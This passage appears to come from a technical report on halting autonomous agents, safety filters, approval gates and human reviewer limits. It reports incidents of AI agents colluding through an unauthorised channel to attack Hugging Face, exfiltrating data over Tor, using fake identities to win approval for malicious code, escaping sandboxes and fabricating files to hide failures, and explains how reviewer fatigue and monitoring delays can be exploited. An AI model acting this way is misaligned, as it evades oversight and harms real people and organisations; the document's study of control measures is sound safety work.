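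An opinion article in Gulf News makes a similar point about business systems. If an agent has already sent a payment instruction to another system, stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, and staff have to find out whether it is pending, is complete or can still be stopped. Stopping further changes to customer records does not correct earlier ones. The article warns against restarting the agent before staff have checked for unfinished transactions and scheduled work. In the hybrid model, that check is condition 2 for the jump from halted back to autonomous.

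The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026. Formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes the NCSC's advice that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. The NCSC adds that stopping the agent's process may not be enough, and that operators may also need to restrict network access rapidly and cut the agent's connection to the infrastructure that runs its model.

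These measures stop new calls, but they do not cancel an instruction that a bank has already accepted. Cutting network access can block a cancellation if the trusted program uses the same connection, so that program needs its own route to the bank. The NCSC also recommends giving credentials the shortest practical lifetime, which limits how long a copy of an agent can keep using them if nobody notices it is still running. But the NCSC acknowledges that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them, so a halt also depends on controls that the agent cannot disable.

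Another approach is to limit what an agent can do before anyone needs to stop it. Guidance quoted by ASIS International recommends prioritizing resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency gains. For example, if every payment stays reversible for a day, halting the agent is safe in many more states, but suppliers wait longer for their money.

California Governor Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 directed an expert panel to consider shutdown mechanisms for advanced AI systems (The Indian Express, 2026). The stalled federal Kill Switch Act would require leading AI companies to be able to shut their systems down quickly and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown when necessary.

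An organisation can test whether a halt works. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which the organisation orders an agent to stop and then checks that it can no longer access any system and has stopped all activity. The article argues for testing agents as a team. It cites OpenAI's internal security tests of July 2026, in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. A team counts as halted only when every agent in it has stopped. For a payment agent, the drill should include a queued payment and a standing order, because an idle process is not evidence that either has been cancelled.

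## Response time: approval before an action, interruption after it

Stopping a machine takes time because a person has to notice a problem, decide what to do and act, and the machine then has to respond. The planner stays in control until the stop takes effect, so a state from which an immediate stop would be safe may be unsafe if the stop comes late.

### What can happen before the stop arrives

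Let S_b be the safe set of the backup controller that takes over after the stop, and let τ be the longest time the stop can take, from the event that should trigger it until it takes effect. Let R(x, τ) contain every state the system can reach from x within τ, for any actions the planner might choose and any disturbance in the stated range. Interruption is reliable at x if

R(x, τ) ⊆ S_b.

The states that pass this test form the *delay-adjusted safe set*. The planner may leave this set only after the trigger occurs. The test covers the whole interval because a quick reviewer may hand over to the backup controller before the interval ends. S_b lies inside the constraint set, so the test also rules out an accident during the delay.

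Suppose the vehicle is on a level road with worn brakes that dependably provide 4 m/s², and a stop takes 1.5 seconds to arrive. At 20 m/s it needs 50 m to brake. If it holds its speed during the delay, it covers another 30 m, so the trigger has to come at 80 m or more. If the planner instead accelerates at 2 m/s², the vehicle covers 32.25 m during the delay and reaches 23 m/s, from which it needs 66.1 m to stop. The total is about 98 m. The extra 18 m is the price of not trusting the planner, and it grows quickly with the delay:

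| Delay (s) | Planner holds 20 m/s (m) | Planner accelerates (m) | Price of distrust (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 56 | 59 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 80 | 98 | 18 |
| 2.5 | 100 | 134 | 34 |
| 5 | 150 | 238 | 88 |
| 10 | 250 | 500 | 250 |

The same calculation underlies responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of driving rules that researchers at Mobileye and Intel proposed for automated cars. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, proves its rule for a car that follows another. For a stationary obstacle, the required distance is

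vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b),

where ρ is the response time, a the maximum acceleration and b the braking rate. When the car in front is moving, the rule subtracts the distance that car would cover in an emergency stop. The proof allows any behaviour during the response time, and full acceleration is the worst case. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in formally verifying these rules, describes how a car uses them. At a safe distance it may accelerate or brake as it likes within its limits, but otherwise it must begin a set evasive response within the reaction time.

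A designer can avoid the extra distance needed for an untrusted planner by restricting the planner during the delay. For example, if an automatic alarm starts the 1.5-second delay, a simple interlock can cut the throttle at the same moment, so 80 m is enough whatever the planner commands. *Vision Zero* (2019) generalises the driving rule similarly, replacing full acceleration followed by braking with a chosen speed profile. The guarantee then depends on the car never exceeding that profile.

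### Delays with a known course

Some delays come from the machine alone, such as the lag between a command and the brakes' response. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) points out that a safety check at the current state is then inadequate, because a command computed now takes effect only after the lag. Until then, the system follows commands already sent, which nobody can change.

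The commands that have been issued but have not yet taken effect are known, so the filter can use them to predict the state at the end of the lag. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) proves that applying the ordinary barrier condition to this predicted state keeps the system safe, assuming that the commands in progress when the filter is switched on do not cause a violation. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the system is guaranteed only to stay within a somewhat larger set. *Input-to-State Safety with Input Delay in Longitudinal Vehicle Control* (2022) extends the method to systems whose equations change with time.

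If the lag is 1.5 seconds and commands to hold 20 m/s have already been sent, the filter needs only 80 m. The 98 m figure applies when a person interrupts a planner that has not yet chosen its actions for the next 1.5 seconds. A planner would also need less room if it had to commit to its commands 1.5 seconds in advance and could not revise them.

### Payments already on their way

The payment agent can keep making calls until a stop takes effect. Suppose it can make a $500 call every five seconds and a stop takes 30 seconds. Six more calls can then execute, adding $3,000. To keep the total within $10,000, the operator must issue the stop when the total is at or below $7,000. If the operator waits until $7,500, the total may reach $10,500.

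Limiting the agent to one call a minute would help more than finding a slightly faster operator. At most one call could then execute during the operator's 30-second response time, so the operator could wait until $9,500 to interrupt.

An automatic check on the total enforces the cap without any of this. A person is more useful against harm that the check cannot detect, such as payments to a swindler. If the constraint is that no money reaches a swindler, a single call violates it, so the delay-adjusted safe set is empty whenever such a call can execute before the stop. By interrupting, the person can only limit the loss, here to the payment that aroused suspicion and up to $3,000 more. Preventing the loss requires a gate before the call.

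### Waiting for approval

While an action is held at an approval gate, the planner cannot affect which states the system can reach, so the planner adds no risk however long the human takes. Disturbances and existing motion can still change the system's state, so waiting is safe only if they cannot take the system out of its safe set before the human answers.

Suppose the payment agent has spent $9,800 and holds a trial subscription that will charge $300 at midnight unless someone cancels it. At six in the evening, the agent requests permission to cancel. The reviewer has gone home and approves the request at nine the next morning, when the total is already $10,100. The agent exceeded its cap because the gate blocked the one action that would have prevented this. The vehicle can wait only half a second for permission to brake when it is at 60 m and 20 m/s with the same worn brakes.

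The operator can exempt actions that only reduce exposure, such as cancelling a charge or braking, from approval, though the gate needs a reliable way to recognise them. A time limit also works if the fallback when it expires is safe. But if the fallback is to approve the request, the gate becomes an interruption control, because the action goes ahead when no one responds.

An approval can also be out of date by the time the action executes. Suppose a reviewer sees a total of $9,400 and decides to approve a $500 payment, but an automatic charge of $200 arrives before the reviewer clicks. The payment would then take the total to $10,100 instead of $9,900. Even a reviewer who makes no mistakes can judge only the state on the screen, so the gate has to repeat the safety check on the current state when the action executes.

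### Checks at intervals

A periodic check adds up to one full interval to the delay, since trouble may start just after a check. If a supervisor looks at the vehicle once a second and then needs 1.5 seconds to stop it, the total delay can reach 2.5 seconds, which raises the required distance at 20 m/s from 98 m to 134 m.

According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI uses an AI reviewer for its frontier training runs and internal coding agents. The reviewer checks an agent's recent activity at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work. The company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which would limit the delay in a way that end-of-turn checks can't, because a turn has no fixed length.

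Half an hour is still long for an agent that acts quickly. At one call every five seconds, the payment agent could make 360 calls between checks and send $180,000. Half-hourly checks alone would protect the $10,000 cap only if the agent made at most one call every 90 seconds. Even that limit works only if the total starts at zero, and it leaves no time for anyone to respond. Such checks suit harm that builds up slowly or that someone can reverse.

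### How long people take

Researchers have studied human response times most thoroughly in automated driving. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on drivers who take over when the car reaches the limits of its automation. They measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input, usually a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent. In a large meta-analysis they discuss, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. In real-road reports from four manufacturers, covering 1,143 takeovers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

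Averages are a poor basis for τ. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which uses the data from the meta-analysis, reports that each of its 519 values is the mean for one experimental condition. The slowest individual drivers therefore do not show up in the data. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses. In one study of noncritical takeovers, individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At a constant 20 m/s, the trigger distance is 104 m for the average of 2.72 seconds and 564 m for 25.7 seconds.

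If a car requests a takeover much earlier, the driver may treat the request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose giving each driver a predicted takeover time plus a buffer. This may well improve typical takeovers, but a prediction is not an upper bound, so the car still needs a safe response if the driver does not react.

The danger of a collision can keep growing after a driver takes over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines 6,206 takeovers recorded on ordinary drives, in cars whose drivers must supervise the automation throughout. In all of them, the driver stayed in lane or kept following another car. In 2,031, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the automation disengaged. For these, the paper compares the lowest *time to collision*, the gap divided by the closing speed, in the five seconds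 before and after disengagement. It was lower after disengagement in 78.5% of cases. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

Those 78.5% of takeovers did not necessarily go badly, because a car can stop in time even if its time to collision falls throughout. By Wang and Zhou's formula, time to collision rises only when the relative deceleration exceeds the square of the closing speed divided by the gap. For a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, 80 m from a stationary obstacle, that threshold is 5 m/s², but braking at 2.5 m/s² is enough to stop in time. The study does show that τ must include the time the brakes take to build up force. It does not measure how long drivers took to notice a problem, because many intervened without any request from the car.

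There are no comparable distributions for AI agents, only a few incidents. The most detailed account is the *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. It describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with open internet access and the developers' cyber-misuse filters switched off. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. On the morning of 28 July 2026, security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through the Tor anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had terminated all the runs and isolated the relevant machines.

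Detection was much slower. The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, and the most serious episode lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026). AISI attributes the delay partly to using general security monitoring rather than monitoring the evaluation in real time. In the most serious episode, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to try to win the required approval of a human maintainer, who refused. An approval step outside AISI therefore blocked the most serious action, while AISI's interruption ended the runs. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it has since added real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls, and has resumed most evaluations.

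OpenAI reports faster detection. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in a September 2026 incident, the company's monitors took no more than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet from a training run, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This met the 30-minute alert target the company had announced in August, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack, its new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) notes that the company ran this reconstruction itself and that no independent validation has appeared.

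The 18 minutes in September cover only the time until the review started, so the full delay before a stop was longer. In those 18 minutes alone, an agent making one $500 payment a minute could send $9,000. In AISI's hour, which excludes the time to detection, it could send $30,000.

### When an automatic filter must act first

The time available at a state x is the largest τ for which R(x, τ) still lies inside S_b. If the longest credible human delay exceeds this time, an automatic filter has to act first.

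At 80 m and 20 m/s, the vehicle with worn brakes and an untrusted planner leaves a driver about 0.95 seconds to take over, which is too little for most drivers. At 200 m it leaves about 4.1 seconds, which is enough for an average takeover but not for a slow one. The payment agent at $9,700 leaves no time to intervene, because its next call may exceed the cap.

*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion article on military systems, applies the same test to the whole sequence of detecting a problem, deciding, delivering the intervention and confirming that it worked. It argues that where events move faster than people, the limits have to be set in advance and enforced by mechanisms that the AI cannot bypass. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that, following the AISI incident, the NCSC's chief technology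 officer, Ollie Whitehouse, also warned against relying on detection after the fact.

An automated response still involves a delay if it begins with detection. OpenAI's system can stop affected workloads in critical cases before anyone investigates, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*. This removes the human part of τ, but the monitor still has to detect the problem, and by then the agent may have done something irreversible. If a single action can cause permanent harm, the filter has to check that action before it runs.

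The filter can also give a human reviewer more time. Once it has parked the vehicle off the road or frozen the agent's payments with no charges pending, the reviewer can take an hour to decide without making the outcome worse.

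## Errors, fatigue and authority of human reviewers

Extra time helps only if the reviewer makes the right decision. A person who approves, interrupts or drives is part of the control loop, and fails at a rate that depends on their workload and on what the planner shows them. A safety argument for the whole loop has to cover those failures.

### Who has the last word

A filter and a person will sometimes disagree, so the designer has to decide in advance whose action reaches the system. Suppose the vehicle with 5 m/s² brakes is travelling at 20 m/s and is 40 m from the obstacle, on the edge of its safe set. The filter requires full braking, but the driver wants to hold speed. If the driver overrides the filter for half a second, the vehicle is 30 m away and can no longer stop in time. So when a human can override the filter, the set is invariant only if the human's commands are safe, and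 no theorem about the filter can establish that.

If the filter overrides the driver, the proof holds whatever the driver does, but the driver loses control when he or she may have information the filter lacks. For example, if the filter classifies a cloud of steam as an obstacle, it stops the vehicle on an open road and the driver can't prevent it. The F-16's ground-collision system lets the pilot override it in such conflicts.

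A third option for the payment agent is to let the human change the constraint instead of bypassing the check. Suppose the agent has spent $9,700 and its owner wants it to pay another $1,000 of invoices. If the owner raises the cap to $11,000 through a separate procedure, the agent can pay the invoices and the check still limits later payments, which it would not do if the owner had switched it off.

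A human operator also complicates the mathematics, because the same driver may act differently in the same position a minute later, which makes the closed loop depend on time as well as on the state. Tezuka (2024) notes in *Safety Assist Control via Zeroing Control Barrier Function* that Nagumo's theorem, in its usual form, does not cover such systems. Tezuka's filter uses a stricter barrier condition that does, and Tezuka proves that the state cannot reach infinity in finite time. The filter's output is also continuous, which matters to passengers; Tezuka cites Japan's National Consumer Affairs Center on the fear that sudden automatic braking causes. The thesis includes experiments with an electric wheelchair that must avoid moving obstacles.

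### Blending a driver's commands with a barrier

Arwashan, Ge and colleagues make the filter's takeover gradual in *Driving with guardian*. They measure how close a car is to the edge of its safe set with a number r, which is 0 at the centre of the set and 1 on its edge. At each step, the filter predicts the worst r that the driver's command u_D could lead to. It also computes the command u* that would keep the worst-case r as low as possible, and applies

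u = cu* + (1 − c)u_D.

The weight c is zero while the predicted r is at most 0.85, then rises linearly to 1 at r = 0.95. At r = 0.9, the driver and the filter contribute equally.

The set stays invariant as long as the filter takes over completely by the time the predicted r reaches 1. Before that point, both commands lead to states inside the set. Because the model is linear and the set is convex, any mixture of the two commands leads to a state between those two, which is also inside. If blending continued beyond r = 1, the mixture would include a command that leads outside the set, and this argument would fail.

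The tests used a driving simulator from the Toyota Research Institute. A car had to stay within 0.5 m of its path at 10 m/s through two bends, while a driver scripted to leave the safe set steered it. Arwashan and colleagues compared blending with *projection*, which replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. They also tried a version with damping, which increases c when r is rising quickly.

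| Method | Fastest change in steering command (rad/s) | Time intervening (s) | Total change to driver's commands (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0.166 | 3.0 | 20.4 |
| Blending without damping | 0.095 | 7.6 | 135.3 |
| Blending with damping | 0.004 | 6.7 | 9.0 |

With damping, the filter intervened for more than twice as long as projection did but changed the driver's commands less than half as much in total. Without damping, it overcorrected, and the car bounced between the sides of its lane. No human took part, so the results do not show whether drivers would prefer a long, gentle correction to a short, sharp one.

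A larger safe set also reduces the number of conflicts. Arwashan and colleagues computed one set in about two seconds and another, with 22 times the volume, in about three hours. A milder scripted driver triggered the filter eight or nine times with the smaller set and never with the larger one. Some of the interference a driver experiences may therefore come from a crude calculation of the safe set rather than real danger.

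### Eighty-three drivers at Silverstone

Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on people in *Safety with Agency*, using a realistic racing game and a model of the Silverstone circuit. Their filter learns a function Q(x, u), the safety value that remains if the driver takes action u in state x. It then applies the action closest to the driver's that satisfies

Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x), with 0 ≤ γ < 1,

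where V is the safety value function. This is the discrete barrier condition with γ in place of 1 − γ. Because Q already accounts for the effect of the action, the filter does not need the game's equations of motion.

The study compared the new filter with a *last-resort filter*, which does nothing until V reaches zero and then overrides the driver's input completely. Both filters used the same learned Q, so they differed only in how they intervened. Twenty-nine people drove with the new filter, 29 with the last-resort filter and 25 with none. Each drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes in the assigned condition, and five more without help. For the middle session, all participants were told only that they might receive AI assistance, so that expecting help would affect every group equally.

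Drivers with the new filter had almost no accidents, and they left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. The differences in collisions were not significant. The new filter was active for 30.3% of the session and the last-resort filter for 19.7%, but the new filter changed the driver's input less on average (0.184 against 0.305). Drivers with the new filter also reported feeling significantly more in control than those with the last-resort filter. Unassisted drivers felt most in control, but not significantly more than drivers with the new filter.

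*Safety with Agency* proves that the filter works if V is the true safety value function. In the experiment, V was a neural network that was trained for three weeks and never verified, so the proof does not guarantee the low accident rate measured there. The training also did not treat other cars as adversaries. A hostile car can always swerve into one beside it, so a filter designed to prevent this would never allow overtaking.

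The study measured how much control drivers felt they had and how closely the car followed their commands. Drivers could never refuse the filter's interventions, so the study does not settle what should happen when the driver is right and the filter is wrong.

### What the filter costs the mission

A filter can slow people down even when they accept it. In a flight simulator at the Georgia Institute of Technology, a person without pilot training works with an automated pilot to find and identify ships, some of which are armed and damage the aircraft if it flies too close. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024) studied this task in *Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews*. The follow-up, *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions* (Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), reports that barrier functions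 improved safety in this task but lengthened missions by as much as 20%.

In the follow-up, which had 21 participants and a revised simulator, the barrier lengthened missions more. The average mission took 229 seconds without a barrier and 367 seconds with one, an increase of 60%. The barrier condition was ḣ ≥ −ch with c fixed at 0.1, which makes the aircraft slow down long before it reaches a danger zone. Jimenez Cortes and colleagues then let c vary between 0.1 and 10, raising it while eye-tracking glasses showed the operator looking at the mission display and lowering it when the operator looked away. With this varying barrier, the average mission took 241 seconds, only 5% longer than without a barrier. Both barriers eliminated almost all damage.

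In principle, a larger c does not weaken the guarantee. But the experiment had no group with a constant, higher c, so the time saved may have come entirely from the looser barrier rather than from tracking the operator's attention. Looking at a display is also weak evidence that someone understands it.

The remaining damage occurred when participants changed the destination at full speed on the edge of a danger zone. The filter's quadratic program then had no solution, although Jimenez Cortes and colleagues had assumed one would always exist. They expect operators to learn to be careful in these situations. That may be realistic, but the guarantee then depends on the human again.

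A related simulator study with 27 participants, *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, compared four behaviours of the automated pilot. Participants were most frustrated when the pilot rejected requested destinations without explanation. When it used the barrier functions, the pilot accepted the destination and flew around the danger, which participants praised in the debriefing. The nearest equivalent for a software agent is a gate that suggests a permitted alternative when it blocks a call.

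### More requests than a reviewer can judge

With an approval gate, the system's performance depends on how fast the reviewer works. If agents send 90 requests an hour to someone who can judge 60, the backlog grows by 30 an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 240 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait four hours. The reviewer can prevent the backlog by spending 40 seconds on each request instead of 60, and under pressure many people probably would. Their decisions would then get worse, and the length of the queue wouldn't show it.

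Delays also grow long when the average is just below 60 requests an hour. In the standard queueing model, where requests arrive at random and review times vary, the average time from request to decision is 1/(60 − λ) hours for λ requests an hour. This is 2 minutes at 30 requests an hour, 10 minutes at 54, and an hour at 59.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list this kind of saturation among the failure modes in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an August report for the Australian government. They also find that an organisation loses control over its safeguards as its agents start dealing with other organisations' agents. For example, a company can slow down its own agents, but it can't stop a supplier's agents from sending requests that the company's reviewers have to judge.

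Fatigue adds a second limit, which depends on how many requests the reviewer has already judged. Turan (2026) models it in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a paper from June. After ℓ reviews, the probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

The reviewer is perfect for the first C reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20%. With C = 25, this happens at the 65th review.

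The data are 125 deliberately difficult actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting folders, installing packages or running disguised commands. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. Simple rules gave the clear cases a risk score, and a language model scored the ambiguous ones. The simulation sent every action above a chosen score to the reviewer and let the rest run. It then counted the dangerous actions that ran because nobody reviewed them or because a tired reviewer approved them.

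| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse in all three cases because the reviewer spent attention on safe actions and had less left for dangerous ones. With C = 25, the reviewer was at the 20% floor for about half of the 125 actions. The absolute numbers are high because the actions are unusually hard and the risk scores are poor.

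The result depends on the scores being better than chance. If the guard chose actions for review at random, sending every action to review would be best, since even the exhausted reviewer in this model catches one dangerous action in five, and no one catches those that skip review. A simpler remedy in the model is to use five rested reviewers, who would catch every dangerous action if each judged 25 actions.

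Turan's result comes from a model, not an experiment on people. Turan chose the shape and slope of the fatigue curve, and says that the advantage of escalating less follows from that choice. Real reviewers also make mistakes when they are fresh, and it isn't always clear what counts as a mistake. When a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, one labelled 87 of the actions safe and another only 45. Agreement among the three was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

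An attacker can exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Suppose the guard escalates 88% of harmless actions and C = 25. Fifty harmless actions produce 44 reviews, so the malicious action is the 45th, and the reviewer misses it with probability 0.02 × (45 − 25) = 40%. If the guard escalates only 26% of harmless actions, the reviewer doesn't start to tire until the attacker has sent about 100. The attacker then has to send more harmless actions, but the attack is still possible. With about 250 harmless actions, the malicious one gets through 80% of the time under either policy.

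### When the agent writes the summary

A reviewer usually sees the agent's description of an action and not the full record behind it, so the agent's error can mislead the reviewer too. A common calculation ignores this and treats the two errors as independent. If an agent proposes a bad payment in 1% of cases and reviewers miss 5% of bad payments, one proposal in 2,000 is a bad payment that gets through. But if the payments are bad because the agent mistook swindlers for suppliers, and its summaries repeat the mistake, reviewers might miss 80% of them. Then one proposal in 125 is a bad payment that gets through, 16 times as many. The 5% figure is useful only if it was measured on the agent's own mistakes, with the agent's own summaries.

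Training agents on human approvals can further weaken review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop. Tired reviewers approve plans that read fluently. If the developer then treats approvals as evidence of success, training rewards confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which encourage even less scrutiny. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers measure approval but want well-examined decisions. The paper also cites research in which agents concealed failures from users, for example by fabricating files.

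Some of their remedies let reviewers form a view without relying on the agent's account. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, and auditors can compare the agent's summaries with the raw log of what it did. For the payment agent, the gate could show the amount and account number from the call itself, next to the account number on file for that supplier, so that the reviewer could check the agent's summary against them.

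Other remedies test the reviewer. An organisation can plant known errors, called *canaries*, among the requests and give reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. Canaries are better at detecting serious lapses than at establishing high reliability. A reviewer who catches all of 20 independent canaries may still miss up to about 14% of such errors, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 canaries without a miss, and reviewing those alone takes five hours at 60 requests an hour. Even then, the bound applies only to errors that resemble the canaries, and an agent's most persuasive mistakes may not resemble them.

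Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also recommend rotations, shared shifts and enforced breaks, and they want reviewers who do not benefit from the approvals they give. These measures have the advantage of working even when the reviewer's judgement has already deteriorated. But theirs is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own. The evidence for individual measures comes from research in other settings, such as studies of doctors who receive too many software alerts. Two of the proposals are new and have no results yet: tracking whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise, and checking whether an agent's style changes as its reviewer tires.

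These measures also have drawbacks. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers might then learn to look attentive by leaving each request open longer. There is also early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI, so a company that competes on convenience has a reason to leave these measures out.

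### Agents that choose when to ask

Another way to save reviewers' attention is to let the agent decide when it needs a human. Overman and Bayati study this choice in *The Oversight Game* (2025). At each step, the agent either acts on its own or asks, while the human chooses at the same time whether to trust or oversee it. If the agent asks, the human's choice determines the outcome, which may be a correction or a shutdown. The agent learns only when to ask, and its original policy stays the same.

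Overman and Bayati's guarantee applies if the interaction is a *Markov potential game*. In such a game, there is a single function for both players such that when either player changes strategy alone, that player's gain equals the change in the function. The simplest example is a game in which both players always receive the same payoff. Under a further condition on how the human values outcomes, they prove that if the agent benefits from acting more autonomously, doing so cannot make the human worse off. In their simulation on a small grid, the agent learned to ask in risky situations and the human learned when to oversee.

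The payment agent shows what the conditions require. Suppose a $500 payment is fraudulent with probability p, a review costs $5 of someone's time, and the reviewer catches fraud with probability r. Asking is worthwhile when

500pr > 5, or p > 0.01/r.

The agent should ask a perfect reviewer when the risk of fraud exceeds 1%, but a reviewer at Turan's 20% floor only when it exceeds 5%. If fraud losses and review costs reduce the agent's reward in the same proportions as its owner's, it learns the thresholds its owner would choose. If its reward is the number of completed payments, it learns never to ask, because every question risks a refusal and brings it no benefit. The agent gains from this and its owner loses. The guarantee cannot apply to such an agent, so a designer has to check the reward before relying on the theorem.

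The theorem also compares the overall performance of the agent and the human, and does not establish that any set of states is invariant. An agent can satisfy its conditions and still make a payment that breaks a hard limit, so the check on the total is still needed. The agent can also ask only about risks it recognises. If a fraudulent invoice looks routine, the agent may estimate the risk of fraud at 0.1% and pay without asking. The designer can partly address this by requiring human approval for some decisions whatever the agent's estimate, such as the first payment to any new account.

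## Certificates for learned planners

A rule that applies regardless of the agent's estimates is also useful when the planner is a neural network that nobody can analyse. A filter built from a known model of the system can make such a planner safe. If engineers learn that model from data, the filter needs an extra margin to cover the model's errors. If a neural network is used as the barrier function or the safety value function, engineers have to check it before they can rely on it.

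### Why the planner drops out of the proof

At each state x, a discrete-time filter allows the actions in

K(x) = {u : h(F(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x)}.

The set K(x) depends on the model F, the barrier function h and the state. The planner's proposal only affects which member of K(x) the filter applies. If K(x) is never empty in the safe set, then h(x_k) ≥ (1 − γ)^k h(x_0) for every sequence of proposals. The proof does not depend on the network's weights, training data or objective, so it covers a planner that is halfway through training, acts at random or contains an attacker's code, provided the planner cannot alter the filter or the filter's sensor readings.

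This is especially valuable in reinforcement learning, where a planner learns by trial and error and has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad. In *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars*, Squires, Odom and Kira (2025) trained planners this way on two simulated tasks. In one, a small aircraft flies past five waypoints while keeping its speed between 15 and 20 m/s, pitch within limits and altitude above 400 m. In the other, the planner tries to drive a car at 70 mph on a two-lane road, changing lanes to pass slower cars.

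In both tasks the equations contain trigonometric functions of the action, so finding the closest safe action is no longer a quadratic program and may take too long. Checking a single action is still easy, because the filter only has to predict the next state and evaluate h there. For each system, Squires and colleagues derived a manoeuvre that always passes the check. The aircraft levels its wings, holds its speed and holds or raises its nose, and the car brakes and straightens up. They then compared three ways to replace an unsafe proposal:

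- apply the manoeuvre itself;
- search the straight line between the proposal and the manoeuvre for the closest action that passes;
- train a second neural network to suggest a closer safe action, and use the line search as a fallback.

Suppose the vehicle with 5 m/s² brakes is 60 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, the filter checks once a second with γ = 1, and the planner proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². Applying the manoeuvre would mean braking at 5 m/s², but the line search finds that holding speed is enough.

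None of the three methods allowed any violations, during training or afterwards. For comparison, Squires and colleagues tested five learning methods without a filter. Each had at least 10,000 unsafe episodes in the flight task, although four of them were built to respect safety limits. The filtered planner earned about as much reward as the fifth, which ignored safety. In the flight task, the crudest override performed about as well as the others and intervened least often, probably because the planner learned to avoid triggering such a large correction. In the car task, the second network earned more reward, but training took three times as long. It also sometimes suggested unsafe actions, which the check caught.

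The car task also shows how a penalty for unsafe behaviour can encourage it. Some of the unfiltered methods appear to have learned to crash early, because a crash brought one penalty and ended the episode, whereas driving on could bring many more.

The absence of violations is good evidence that the derivation and the code are correct, but little evidence that the model is accurate, because the simulator and the filter used the same equations. The lane-merging proof also assumes that the other cars stay in their lanes, never reverse and brake at no more than 2.87 m/s². Many real cars can brake more than twice as hard, and some drivers cut in.

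### The margin for a learned model

When nobody can write down the equations of motion, engineers fit a model f̂ to recorded states, actions and rates of change. Suppose the real system follows ẋ = f̂(x, u) + e, where the error e has size at most ε, and the gradient of h has size at most L. Then

ḣ = ∇h · f̂(x, u) + ∇h · e ≥ ∇h · f̂(x, u) − Lε.

The filter can compute only the term with f̂. To guarantee ḣ ≥ −α(h), it has to enforce

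∇h · f̂(x, u) ≥ −α(h) + Lε.

In effect, this treats the model's error as a worst-case disturbance. In discrete time, the condition becomes h(F̂(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x) + Lε, where F̂ is the learned one-step model and ε bounds the error in the predicted next state.

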